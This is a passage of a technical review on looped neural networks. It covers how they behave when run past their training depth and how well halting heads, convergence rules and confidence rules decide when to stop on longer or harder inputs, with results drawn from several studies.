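Because the gradient covers only the last $k$ iterations, and the starting point varies, the network has little opportunity to learn a step that works only at, say, the fifth iteration. Bansal and colleagues trained with $m = 30$ and chose $\alpha$ separately for each task. The table gives the accuracy at each network's best iteration:

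| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 94.6% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss | 97.7% | 11.3% | 86.1% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement on long strings and large mazes. The progressive loss mainly helped the long-string networks reach their best accuracy in 237 iterations instead of 466, and made results on the largest mazes more consistent between training runs. On chess, either change alone raised the best accuracy by more than three points, but only networks with both changes avoided overthinking and kept their accuracy over many iterations.

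The averages also leave out networks that failed to fit their training data, including about half of the chess networks and 6 of the 20 trained on prefix sums with the progressive loss alone. A designer would have to discard such runs too.

The networks with both changes were trained on 9 × 9 grids with at most 30 iterations, but they solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 cells, a size that took about 2,000 iterations. Of the 26 failures, 20 had only one wrong pixel. This is both iteration extrapolation and problem extrapolation.

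Further tests support the explanation that these networks settle on a solution. In networks with recall, the change in the state shrank with each iteration, while in those without recall it grew enormously. Bansal and colleagues also let a network solve one maze, then replaced its state with the finished state from another. Networks with recall returned to the correct solution at least 97 per cent of the time. Those without it always failed, but they could not have succeeded, because the state was their only source of information about the maze. Adding random noise after the first iteration was a fairer test, because some of that information could survive in the state. Networks with recall still solved every maze, and the others solved none.

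Starting from partial solutions seems to improve sampled-depth training. If $n$ is always zero, the progressive loss draws a random number of iterations from the usual start. With recall, this version solved 90.3 per cent of the 512-bit strings, compared with 97.1 per cent when $n$ varied. The size of the benefit is uncertain because results varied by about six points with $n$ fixed at zero and two points otherwise.

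In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised running time by giving later iterations a larger coefficient in the loss. These networks solved 93.8 per cent of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones, and only 72.5 per cent of the 512-bit strings. Many halting losses also push networks to finish early, which may make it harder for them to learn a method that works over long runs.

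### Path independence

The update $0.8h + 0.3$ converges to 1.5 from any starting value. If a disturbance moved the state to 5, the network would return to the correct range after nine iterations. With the growing update, a state at 5 would move further away. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a network path independent if, for a given input, it ends up behaving the same way wherever its state started. The state may settle at one value or repeat a cycle, provided that every start leads to the same value or cycle.

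One proposed way to measure this property is to run the network on two inputs until it settles, then run it again on each input, starting from the other input's final state. The measure compares the direction of each new final state with that of the original final state for the same input. A score of 1 means that they point the same way, as they would if the starting state had no lasting effect.

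The experiments used equilibrium models, looped networks that aim to find a fixed point and use it as their output. Across tasks including prefix sums and mazes, networks that scored higher on path independence were more accurate when they ran for far more iterations than in training. Path-independent networks generally improved with extra iterations, while path-dependent ones got worse.

Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly. Training with random starting states or a random number of solver steps raised both path independence and accuracy on harder problems, while adding a penalty that discouraged path independence lowered both. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation, though random starts and depths also train a network on a wider range of states, which may itself improve accuracy.

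Path independence requires input injection, because a network whose final state doesn't depend on its starting state must receive the problem another way. Avoiding overthinking does not strictly require injection, since a network without it could have a separate resting state for each possible answer and stop changing once it reached one. Such a network would be path dependent, because a disturbance could move it to another answer, but extra iterations would do no harm. Injection also doesn't ensure stability. If the update is $1.1h$ plus a constant supplied by the input, the state can still grow without limit.

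A designer can guarantee that a network settles by limiting the block's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the block can stretch the distance between two states. The constant is 1.1 for the growing update and 0.8 for the settling one. If it is below 1 for a given input, all starting states converge on a single fixed point. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, apply Lipschitz constraints to Deep Thinking networks to make their learning more stable.

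The guarantee covers convergence but not correctness, as the update that settles at 2.5 shows. A strict limit on the Lipschitz constant can also weaken information that has to travel far. Suppose each iteration carries information five positions along a 512-bit string, so that the first bit takes about 100 iterations to affect the last position. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, the state's distance from the fixed point has by then shrunk to at most a few ten-billionths of its original value. Changing the first bit can therefore hardly alter the final state at the last position, although for prefix sums it should reverse the answer there. A constant of 0.99 allows about 37 per cent of the distance to remain, so the limit has to be close to 1 for such problems. Anil and colleagues left the block unconstrained, partly because it was unclear whether such limits reduce what a network can compute.

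### Following a chain of facts

Looped transformers have a similar problem when they combine facts stored in their weights. Kohli and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts that link 200 entities through ten relations. Each question names an entity and a series of relations to follow from it. Each relation is one hop, so finding the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* would take two hops.

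The first set of facts made extrapolation look easier than it was. Networks trained on up to 40 hops answered 80-hop questions well, but tests on their internal states showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In the revised set, each relation matches every entity with exactly one entity, and no two entities share a match, so the last few relations are no longer enough to predict the answer.

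Training began with single facts and two-hop questions, and added another hop whenever accuracy reached 95 per cent. The first two columns of results below come from networks that continued until they could not learn longer chains. The last column comes from networks that all trained on chains of up to 12 hops.

| Iterations in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain solved with extra iterations | Longest solved after training on 12 hops |
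|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |
| Sampled, 2 to 8 | at least 19 hops | more than 24 hops | 19 hops |

When run for the same number of iterations as in training, every network struggled on chains longer than those it had learned. Extra iterations let networks solve longer chains, but only if they had been trained with more than four iterations. Sampled-depth training had no advantage over a fixed eight iterations when both learned from the same data, as the last column shows. It appears to reach furthest mainly because it let the network learn longer chains during training. It averaged about four iterations, so it also used less compute per training example.

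Extra iterations eventually stopped helping. To see why, Kohli and colleagues measured the logit margin, the network's score for the correct entity minus its score for the best wrong one. The answer is right as long as the margin is positive. The margin rose to a peak and then declined in every network and at every chain length, but it declined much more slowly in networks trained with sampled depths. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make those answers wrong.

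A decline in the margin doesn't always reduce accuracy. Across three training runs, the networks with sampled depth were largely resistant to overthinking, even though their margins fell after the peak. But they gained nothing beyond 15 iterations on chains longer than those in training. Kohli and colleagues add a stopping rule based on whether the prediction has settled and is confident.

Raising the maximum number of iterations in training from 8 to 12 or 16 did not consistently help networks go further beyond their training. Kohli and colleagues compared the longest chain each network could solve with the longest it had learned, and the ratio showed no clear trend with either the maximum or the size of the block. Raising the maximum may still make networks more capable, since the ratio would stay the same if both lengths grew together.

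The starting weights also mattered. In the main experiments, Kohli and colleagues set some of the block's weights to zero so that the untrained block left its state unchanged. With the usual random weights, five training runs at a fixed five iterations gave very different results. Three solved longer chains with extra iterations and then, as expected, got worse as the iterations continued. One improved and stayed stable, and another was stable but gained nothing. All five used the same architecture, data and number of iterations, so these alone do not determine whether a network overthinks.

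None of these networks used input injection. Kohli and colleagues report that adding it did not solve the problem, but they give this only one sentence and no figures, so it is unclear which form they tried, whether it slowed the decline, or whether they combined it with anything like the progressive loss. The result is plausible because injection restores the question but does not correct errors in looking up the facts, which are stored in the block's weights. It also agrees with the chess results, where recall alone was not enough.

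### Language models past their usual depth

Ouro's final training used four iterations, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with up to eight. The reasoning models in this table are versions of Ouro fine-tuned to write out long solutions. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Model and test | 4 iterations | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
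| 2.6B base, MMLU | 74.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| 2.6B reasoning, AIME 2025 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 24.3% |

The base models decline slowly. The smaller reasoning model improves slightly at the fifth iteration, while the larger one loses about half its accuracy by the eighth. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model already did better after three iterations than after four, scoring 70.3 per cent against 64.7, but the test has only 30 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

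Written reasoning can magnify the effect of a small fault. If running too long caused one fatal error in every 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token solution would avoid them all only about 37 per cent of the time. In a multiple-choice question, the same fault has only one chance to cause an error. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller reasoning model also writes long solutions and its performance declines far less.

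The larger model's construction may contribute. Zhu and colleagues made it by duplicating the original 24 layers to form a block of 48, after they had reduced training from eight iterations to four. At eight iterations it applies 384 layers, twice as many as it ever applied in training. The smaller model had run eight iterations during its first 3 trillion training tokens, and the later training at four may have weakened its ability to run at that depth. This difference doesn't explain the results for the base models, where the larger one loses slightly less on MMLU.

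Zhu and colleagues report that harmful responses kept becoming less common past four iterations, even as accuracy on the standard tests declined.

Geiping and colleagues trained their 3.5-billion-parameter model with 32 iterations on average, occasionally many more. It shows no comparable decline on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Iterations | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
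|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.9% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

The differences are within the test's normal noise. This is good evidence that the extra iterations do little harm, but not that they would help on harder problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on this test stops improving after about 8 to 12 iterations, so nearly all of the 1,024 are unnecessary. Its accuracy is also low, given that guessing would score 25 per cent. On school mathematics problems, a version with averaged weights improved only from 46.9 to 47.2 per cent between 32 and 64 iterations, and Geiping and colleagues do not report results for that test at 1,024.

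The training has much in common with the methods that worked for Deep Thinking networks. It uses input injection and random starting states, and it computes gradients through only the last eight iterations. On long runs, this resembles the progressive loss, because many iterations receive no gradient before the last few do. The block also rescales its state at the end of each iteration, which keeps the values in the state from growing without limit.

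For many tokens, the model's state approaches a fixed point, but for others it circles through a repeating pattern or drifts steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the drift could help the model count its iterations. The same tokens show the same patterns from different random starts, which is consistent with path independence in Anil and colleagues' broader sense. Accuracy can stay constant even when the state never settles, because only the decoded answer has to remain right. In the one-number example, a state that alternated between 1.2 and 1.8 would always decode to the correct answer.

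A network can also be stable, and so avoid overthinking, because its iterations do nothing useful. In one failed training run, Geiping and colleagues' model learned to ignore its incoming state, so its predictions were equally good after one iteration and after 32.

### Inherent or a product of training

Repeating a block does not always cause overthinking. Deep Thinking networks with recall and the progressive loss remained accurate over thousands of iterations, and the model by Geiping and colleagues did so over a thousand. In five training runs by Kohli and colleagues, networks of the same design either got worse or stayed stable depending on the random seed. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training does not constrain how a network behaves past the last iteration used in training, so the outcome depends on which solution training reaches.

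It is less clear which changes make large models stable. Geiping and colleagues' model differs from Ouro in its input injection, random starting states and sampled depths. It also ran the block an average of 32 times in training, against four or eight for Ouro, and the two models differ in data and size. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time in language models of this scale. The small-network results suggest that input injection and varied training both help, but their relative importance differs between prefix sums, mazes, chess and chains of facts. Researchers are still developing training methods. *DART* (2026), for instance, proposes an adversarial method for solving harder problems than those in training, without changing the architecture or learning when to stop.

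The stable model is also less accurate when it runs for only a few iterations. On ARC-Challenge, it scores 28.0 per cent after four iterations and 35.2 after eight, compared with 38.2 after 32 in the same set of tests. A network trained to remain accurate over long runs may therefore be less suited to early halting. A network trained for a few iterations gives usable answers early, but those answers may get worse if it keeps running.

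Stability on easy inputs also doesn't show that a network can solve harder ones. An input that needs 500 iterations requires useful progress at each of them, and most of these models have not been tested on this. Deep Thinking networks made such progress on large mazes, where the same local operations work at any size. Kohli and colleagues' transformers did so only up to a point. On longer chains, their answers were weaker even at the best iteration, so preventing the later decline would not have been enough to make them reliable.

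## Whether learned stopping carries over to longer and harder inputs

A network with a halting head can fail on a long input in three ways. In a block failure, no number of iterations gives the right answer. In a stopping failure, some iteration gives the right answer, but the head selects a different one. In a cap failure, the network would reach the right answer with more iterations, but the iteration cap ends the run first. The fix depends on the type of failure, because a better head cannot repair a block failure and a higher cap helps only with cap failures.

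Kuo and colleagues use two measures that help to tell them apart. Oracle accuracy counts an input as solved if any iteration up to a limit $T$ gives the right answer. Policy accuracy counts only the answer at the iteration $\tau$ that the exit rule picks:

$$A_{\text{oracle}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le t \le T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y]\Big], \qquad A_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\tau} = y]\big].$$

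Suppose a network reaches the right answer at some iteration on 45 of 100 long inputs, and the head stops at a right answer on 39 of those. Then 6 inputs are stopping failures, and the 55 on which the network never reaches the right answer are block or cap failures. Raising the iteration limit $T$ helps distinguish the two, because if the network then reaches the right answer on an input, that input was a cap failure.

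Oracle accuracy uses the correct answer to choose the iteration, so it can overstate a network's ability on questions with few possible answers. If a network made a new random guess at each of ten iterations on a yes-or-no question, at least one guess would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Kuo and colleagues avoid this by requiring every symbol of a long output to be right. Low oracle accuracy can also be partly due to the head, because a jointly trained head affects what the block learns.

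### Small scores add up

A stopping failure can follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose the conditional halting probability never falls below $\delta$. The chance that the network is still running after $t$ iterations is then at most $(1-\delta)^t$, so a rule that waits for an accumulated probability of $q$ stops no later than iteration

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-\delta)} \right\rceil.$$

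If the halting score is at least $\delta = 0.05$ at every iteration, a network that stops when its cumulative halting probability reaches 90 per cent runs at most 45 iterations, however long the input is. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) sums the scores instead, so it reaches its threshold of 0.99 by iteration 20. A network that draws its stopping point at random runs at most 20 iterations on average.

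The limit can stay hidden during training. A head that outputs 0.1 for every unfinished state causes no early exits under a 90 per cent threshold on inputs that need 20 iterations, because the accumulated probability is only 86 per cent after 19. But it stops every longer input at iteration 22. The table gives the highest constant score that still lets a network run as long as it needs to:

| Iterations needed | 90% threshold | 20% threshold | ACT, total of 0.99 |
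|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.4% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 0.38% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.46% | 0.045% | 0.20% |
| 2,000 | 0.12% | 0.011% | 0.05% |

A sigmoid can produce such low scores. Training on the expected loss also lowers the scores of unfinished states, since stopping there gives wrong answers, but this effect weakens as the scores fall. With a score of 0.001 at each of 20 iterations, the network puts only about 2 per cent of its probability on stopping at those iterations, so training on short inputs does little to lower the scores further.

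Exit rules that don't use accumulated probability avoid this limit, but a rule that picks the most probable iteration depends on the maximum number of iterations allowed at test time. If every halting score is 0.05 and the cap is 30, the leftover probability assigned to the last iteration is 23 per cent, so the network runs all 30. With a cap of 60, the leftover is only 4.8 per cent, less than the 5 per cent at the first iteration, so the network stops there.

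### Priors and states from short inputs

A prior fitted to short inputs can create the floor in the halting scores. If training inputs need about 20 iterations, the matching geometric prior has a $\lambda$ of 0.05, and a head that followed it would output 0.05 at every iteration and stop by iteration 45. The prior has no direct effect after training, but the head keeps the scores it learned under it. ACT's ponder cost also raises the scores and has a similar effect.

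Past the training cap, the head also scores states that never occurred in training, and a linear head is sensitive to gradual drift in the state. Suppose its output before the sigmoid is −4 at iteration 20, a score of 0.018, and drift adds 0.1 per iteration. The score then reaches 0.5 at iteration 60, whether or not the network has finished. Drift in the opposite direction would keep the network from ever stopping.

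### Parity with more nonzero elements

Banino and colleagues tested extrapolation on Graves's parity task. They trained on vectors with 1 to 48 nonzero elements and tested on harder ones with 49 to 96. Every vector had 96 elements, so the test inputs were no longer than the training inputs. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT stayed at chance. PonderNet ran about five steps, compared with about three on the original parity task.

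The result is more impressive because PonderNet stops at random. If the first three of those steps gave useless answers and had scores of 0.05, about 14 per cent of runs would stop too early, and half of those would be wrong. The head's early scores must therefore have been very low on inputs harder than any in training, unless the early answers were already right.

But five steps is well below the training cap of 20, so the network solved harder problems without running longer than it had in training. The test also doesn't isolate the halting head's contribution. Summing the halting scores can't explain ACT's failure, because ACT can run five iterations with scores of up to 0.25. It more likely failed because of what its network learned to compute. A block trained with a per-step loss and then run for a fixed five steps might have done as well as PonderNet.

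### Addition at up to 1.8 times the trained length

The best evidence for a learned halting head on longer inputs comes from decimal addition. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained single-layer looped transformers with a PonderNet head that halts each token separately. The models write the lowest digit first, as in addition by hand, and have no position labels or input injection.

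| Digits in training | Digits with over 99% of sums correct | Ratio | Training cap | Test cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | up to 13 | 1.3 | 50 | 60 |
| 1–20 | up to 34 | 1.7 | 40 | 120 |
| 1–40 | up to 72 | 1.8 | 55 | 200 |

The number of iterations kept growing with the length of the answer. On the longest sums, many of which it got wrong, the middle model averaged up to about 60 iterations, beyond its training cap of 40. It stopped once the accumulated probability reached 20 per cent, so its scores before stopping must have averaged below about 0.4 per cent. Its prior had a mean of four iterations, but with a $\beta$ of 0.01 the penalty was too weak to keep the head near that number. The head clearly learned to give scores low enough to keep iterating on inputs longer than any in training.

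To find out what the iterations did, Ibrahimli and colleagues checked when each digit of the answer became readable in the network's state. Later digits became readable at later iterations, and the halting probability rose soon after. The model may use the extra iterations mostly to find the right pair of digits, since it has no position labels and already has access to the lower digits of its answer. It did about as well on sums with long chains of carries as on other sums until near the length at which it failed. Ibrahimli and colleagues acknowledge that these observations are correlational.

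Their control was a network with no halting head that always ran 40 iterations. It learned sums of up to 20 digits but did much worse than the halting models on sums of 21 to 30 digits. They conclude that halting helps the network extrapolate. The control supports this only weakly, because it was a single run and removing the head also removed PonderNet's loss, which trains the predictions at many iterations. A network with fixed loss weights on all iterations would show whether the learned stopping distribution matters or whether training at many depths is enough.

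Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest that accuracy may eventually fall because of the cap, the prior's bias toward short runs, or drift in the state. They note that the network can fail before it runs out of iterations. The rising ratio in the table is hard to interpret because the caps and the prior changed along with the training length.

### Longer paths and larger mazes

ACT did better on images than on parity. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues added ACT to looped convolutional networks in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023). In one task, the network judges whether two discs lie at the ends of the same dashed path. They trained it on paths of 9, 14 and 18 segments and tested it on paths of 21 and 24. In the other task, the network traces the route through a maze after training on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 grids.

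| Block and stopping rule | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19 × 19 mazes | 25 × 25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, ACT | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU, ACT | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hConvGRU, as many iterations as in training | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| hConvGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |

Guessing scores 50 per cent on the path task and zero on the maze task. Both ACT networks ran for more iterations on harder images, and within the maze task the number of iterations rose with the length of the route. The head therefore responded to levels of difficulty that were not in its training data.

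It is less clear how much this improved accuracy, because the rows with ACT use different blocks from the rows without it. The block can matter more than the head, since a simpler looped network with ACT failed to learn either task, even at the training difficulties. The two hConvGRU rows do use the same block. On mazes, running the network until its state settled gave three times the accuracy of running it for the training number of iterations, so many of its failures with the training number came from stopping too soon. On paths, running it until its state settled reduced its accuracy to chance.

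Veerabadran and colleagues say the networks run well beyond the number of iterations used in training. That doesn't fit the path task, where the longest paths took at most about nine iterations and the networks had trained with up to 12. By Le and colleagues' standard, this is problem extrapolation without iteration extrapolation, as in PonderNet's parity test.

### More iterations without more right answers

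A head can respond sensibly to unfamiliar inputs even when the block fails on them. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks use more iterations where a problem needs them, using a looped transformer called ANIRA. One version picks each token's depth before the loop begins, and the other decides after every iteration whether to continue. Both used up to six iterations on classic algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, and training included only some input sizes.

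The average number of iterations rose with input size, as intended. But accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from training, even sizes between two that the network had learned. These intermediate sizes shouldn't need more iterations than the larger size the network already solves, so neither the cap nor a shortage of iterations is a likely cause. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the block learned separate solutions for particular sizes. Their code builds on Llama 2, a language model that gives every token a position, which may have made such solutions easier to learn.

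They also trained four networks on MANO, the arithmetic expressions that Popescu and colleagues used, with 3 to 16 operations, and tested them on expressions with up to 30. All four, including a looped network with no head and an ordinary transformer, were nearly perfect within the training range and much worse beyond it. The version that decides after every iteration lost accuracy more slowly than the others, but its accuracy on the longest expressions was still low. The cap was 14 iterations, so cap failures may account for some of the errors on longer expressions.

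The stopping signal seems to remain useful on longer expressions. Popescu and colleagues found that on MANO expressions harder than those in training, their networks without halting heads stayed uncertain for more iterations and their states settled more slowly. A halting head that used this uncertainty could run the network for longer on such expressions, though the extra iterations might not produce the right answer.

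On a task of listing everything that a given node in a graph depends on, the version of ANIRA that decides in advance when to stop relied mainly on the number of connections at a node, a fixed feature of the graph. The version that decides along the way also used the search's progress, such as its depth. Progress is a better guide on unfamiliar inputs, because the relation between how a problem looks and how hard it is may change.

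Difficulty in ordinary language was harder to detect. Moosa and colleagues added both kinds of head to a looped Llama model with eight iterations and tested it on school mathematics questions with zero, one or two extra clauses. The version that decides along the way scored 43.7, 23.0 and 5.1 per cent on the three sets, using an average of 4.1, 4.1 and 4.0 iterations. It was nearly as accurate as running all eight iterations, which scored 46.3, 23.5 and 5.8 per cent, but it didn't use more iterations on the harder questions.

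### A working block and a head that cannot stop it

In the reverse case, the block solves almost every problem, but the halting head cannot detect when the block has finished. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, turned a small Qwen model into a looped network by repeating its middle 12 layers. Each question in the task lists who passes a token to whom and asks who holds it after a stated number of passes. Shapiro trained the block to perform one pass per iteration. After training on up to 12 passes, the block stayed at least 70 per cent accurate through 18.

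Shapiro then froze the block and trained only a halting head, with these results on 768 new questions:

| How the network stops | Right number of iterations |
|---|---|
| Forced exit at the number in the question | 759 correct answers (98.8%) |
| Head trained on the correct number | 70 (9.1%) |
| Head trained with PonderNet's loss | 64 (8.3%) |

The PonderNet head always ran to the maximum depth, which is correct for one question in 12. The head trained directly on the correct number of steps did hardly better. In a third test, on a version of the model with fewer trained parameters, the head also stopped at a single depth, but a different one.

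The task makes stopping unusually hard. After three passes, the state identifies the person who holds the token at that point, which is a complete answer. Another iteration would make that answer wrong if the question is about three passes, but is necessary if it is about seven. The head therefore needs both the number of passes in the question and the number the network has performed. It reads an average of the states over all tokens, and Shapiro argues that this average probably doesn't contain the number in the question. The block never needed that number, because the training program always set the number of iterations.

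These questions were within the trained range, so longer inputs were not the cause. The result still shows that a good block guarantees little, and that freezing the network doesn't always make a head easy to train, although it did for Popescu and colleagues on MANO.

### Four ways to choose the training depth

Kuo and colleagues provide the fullest comparison, with oracle and policy accuracy for four tasks: binary addition, Dyck-1 (a test of nested brackets), listing a string's distinct symbols in order of appearance, and copying a string. All their networks repeat a three-layer block with input injection and no position labels. They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols.

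The networks differ in the number of iterations at which training scores them. Three follow a schedule set by hand: always 20 iterations, as many as the input length $n$, or a random number within five of $n$. None may exceed 20 in training. The fourth learns its schedule with a halting head. For each training example, the program draws an iteration $\tau$ from the head's stopping distribution, trains the block on the loss there, and moves the head's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

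$$(R - b)\, \nabla_{\phi} \ln p_{\tau}, \qquad R = -\ell_{\tau},$$

where $b$ is a running average of past rewards. If losses have averaged 0.5 and the loss at the drawn iteration is 0.2, then $R - b$ is 0.3 and that iteration becomes more likely. If the loss is 0.9, it becomes less likely. A small entropy reward keeps the draws varied. The head's gradient doesn't reach the block, so the head influences the block only by choosing which iterations to train.

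At test time, the first schedule runs 20 iterations, the next two run $n$, and the learned head takes its most probable iteration up to a cap of 30. Each cell gives oracle accuracy, then policy accuracy, averaged over the longer inputs:

| Task | Always 20 | Length $n$ | Within five of $n$ | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
| Nested brackets | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
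| Distinct symbols | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copying | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

On the first three tasks, the learned schedule is the most accurate by either measure and the most consistent between training runs. On nested brackets, the standard deviation of its oracle accuracy was 3.6 points, compared with 33.3 when training matched the input length. But the network with the learned schedule still fails on most long additions. It produces no right answer at any tested iteration on 55 per cent of them, and a perfect exit rule would raise its policy accuracy by only about six points.

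Even that gap isn't entirely due to the head's errors. The head is capped at 30 iterations, while the oracle searches up to $n + 2$, so on a 60-digit sum the oracle can use iterations that the head can't. On inputs of length 20, the head can pick an iteration later than any the oracle searched. The two averages also come from somewhat different sets of training runs.

Random schedules provide most of the stability without a halting head. Training at random depths within five iterations of $n$ leaves a gap of 1.3 to 4.4 points, the smallest on every task. When Kuo and colleagues instead averaged the losses over the same range of iterations in every update, addition results varied even less between runs, although oracle accuracy fell from 30.9 to 27.6 per cent. Training at several nearby depths, whether or not they are chosen randomly, is enough to make the exact stopping point less important.

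On copying, the learned schedule has the lowest oracle accuracy of the four, at 43.2 per cent. Its gap is only 1.9 points and its results hardly vary between runs, so the head reliably picks good iterations from a block that does not extrapolate. Kuo and colleagues describe this as stabilising a suboptimal computation. This may happen because the head favours the iterations with the lowest loss on short strings, which may suit a method that fails on long ones. Bansal and colleagues' penalty on running time had a similar effect on large mazes.

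The method is also sensitive to its settings. On addition, oracle accuracy was 12.5 per cent with no entropy reward, 45.0 with a reward weight of 0.001 and 31.4 with a weight of 0.1. Raising the training cap from five to ten increased accuracy from 26.3 to 48.7 per cent, but with a cap of 20 it was 45.0.

A head trained with a PonderNet-style loss reached 29.4 per cent on addition, and its results varied by 15.1 points between runs. The feedback loop that Kuo and colleagues suspect can't fully explain this, because drawing $\tau$ from the stopping distribution trains each iteration in the same proportions, on average, as the PonderNet-style loss. The noise in the draws or the different regularisation may also matter.

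### What the successes have in common

Success does not depend on the training loss alone. PonderNet's loss worked for parity and for Ibrahimli and colleagues' addition task, but it did poorly on Kuo and colleagues' addition task and failed completely on Shapiro's frozen network. The two addition tasks also differ in digit order. Ibrahimli and colleagues' models write the lowest digit first, so each digit depends only on input and output the model already has, whereas Kuo and colleagues' models start with the highest digit, which can depend on a carry from the other end of the number.

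There is more reason to expect learned stopping to carry over to longer and harder inputs when the network's state shows that the work is done. When a digit becomes readable, or a route reaches the exit of a maze, the halting head can detect a signal that looks much the same on short and long inputs. In Shapiro's task, the state looks equally finished after every pass. A count of iterations or an estimate from the input's size can replace such a signal within the training range, but there is less reason to expect either to work beyond it.

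The block also has to perform a step that works at any size. The convolutional networks apply the same local operation everywhere in an image, and the addition models have no position labels to memorise. ANIRA's failures at sizes between those in training suggest that its block did not perform such a step. Leaving out position labels isn't enough, though, because Kuo and colleagues left them out and their networks still failed on most long sums.

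The successful tests also went only a short way beyond the training inputs. The hardest test inputs were about twice as hard as the training inputs on parity, up to 1.8 times as long on addition, and 1.3 times as long on the path task. On nested brackets, the learned schedule did well at about three times the training length, but it used at most 30 iterations, compared with up to 20 in training. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues' largest mazes took about 2,000 iterations, with no halting head. A head with a 90 per cent threshold would allow a run that long only if its scores averaged below about 0.12 per cent until the maze was solved. None of these experiments tested a head over close to that many iterations.

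## Stopping by convergence or confidence instead of a trained head

A halting head learns what a finished state looks like from its training inputs, and what it learns may not apply to longer ones. A network can instead stop when its state or prediction stops changing (convergence) or when its prediction looks certain (confidence). These rules require setting little more than a threshold, and on Ouro they did about as well as the trained gate.

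Column-by-column addition is the ideal case for stopping by convergence. Once no carries remain, another iteration changes neither the sum nor the carries, so a network that stops when nothing changes stops at the right answer, however long the numbers are. But a trained block may never converge, or it may converge to a wrong answer.

### The main rules

Let $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ be the latest step of the state, and $p_t$ the predicted distribution after iteration $t$. The network stops when one of these conditions holds, where $\epsilon$ and $c$ are thresholds that the designer picks:

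| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Small state change | $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert < \epsilon$ |
| Small KL divergence | $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, p_{t-1}) < \epsilon$ |
| Low entropy | $H(p_t) < \epsilon$ |
| High top probability | $\max_y p_t(y) > c$ |
| Small second-order change | $\lVert \Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1} \rVert < \epsilon$, twice in a row |

The first and last rules use only the state, so they need almost no extra computation. The other three need a decoded prediction at every iteration, which in a language model means computing a score for every token in the vocabulary. Entropy and top probability usually agree, but entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top answer has 90 per cent, the entropy is 0.33 nats when the other 10 per cent is on a single alternative, and 0.85 nats when it is split equally among 199.

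Geiping and colleagues use the KL rule in their language model, which had no special training for early stopping. Le and colleagues report that early exits raised this model's output per second by 30 to 37 per cent in a scheduling experiment. The experiment replayed exit decisions recorded beforehand, so the figure leaves out the time needed to make them.

### Three hard cases

A network's prediction may stay almost the same for a few iterations even though it has not settled on an answer. A network may also give a confident wrong answer for a few iterations before correcting it. In both cases, the state is still moving unevenly. In a third case, the answer is right and final, but the state keeps alternating between two values.

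| Rule | Undecided pause | Confident wrong answer | Right answer, alternating state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state change | continues | continues | never stops |
| Small KL divergence | stops too early | stops too early | stops |
| Low entropy | continues | stops too early | stops |
| High top probability | continues | stops too early | stops |
| Small second-order change | continues | continues | never stops |
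| KL and entropy together | continues | stops too early | stops |

The two state rules handle the first two cases only because the state is still changing. If the state converged to a confident wrong answer, every rule in the table would stop there.

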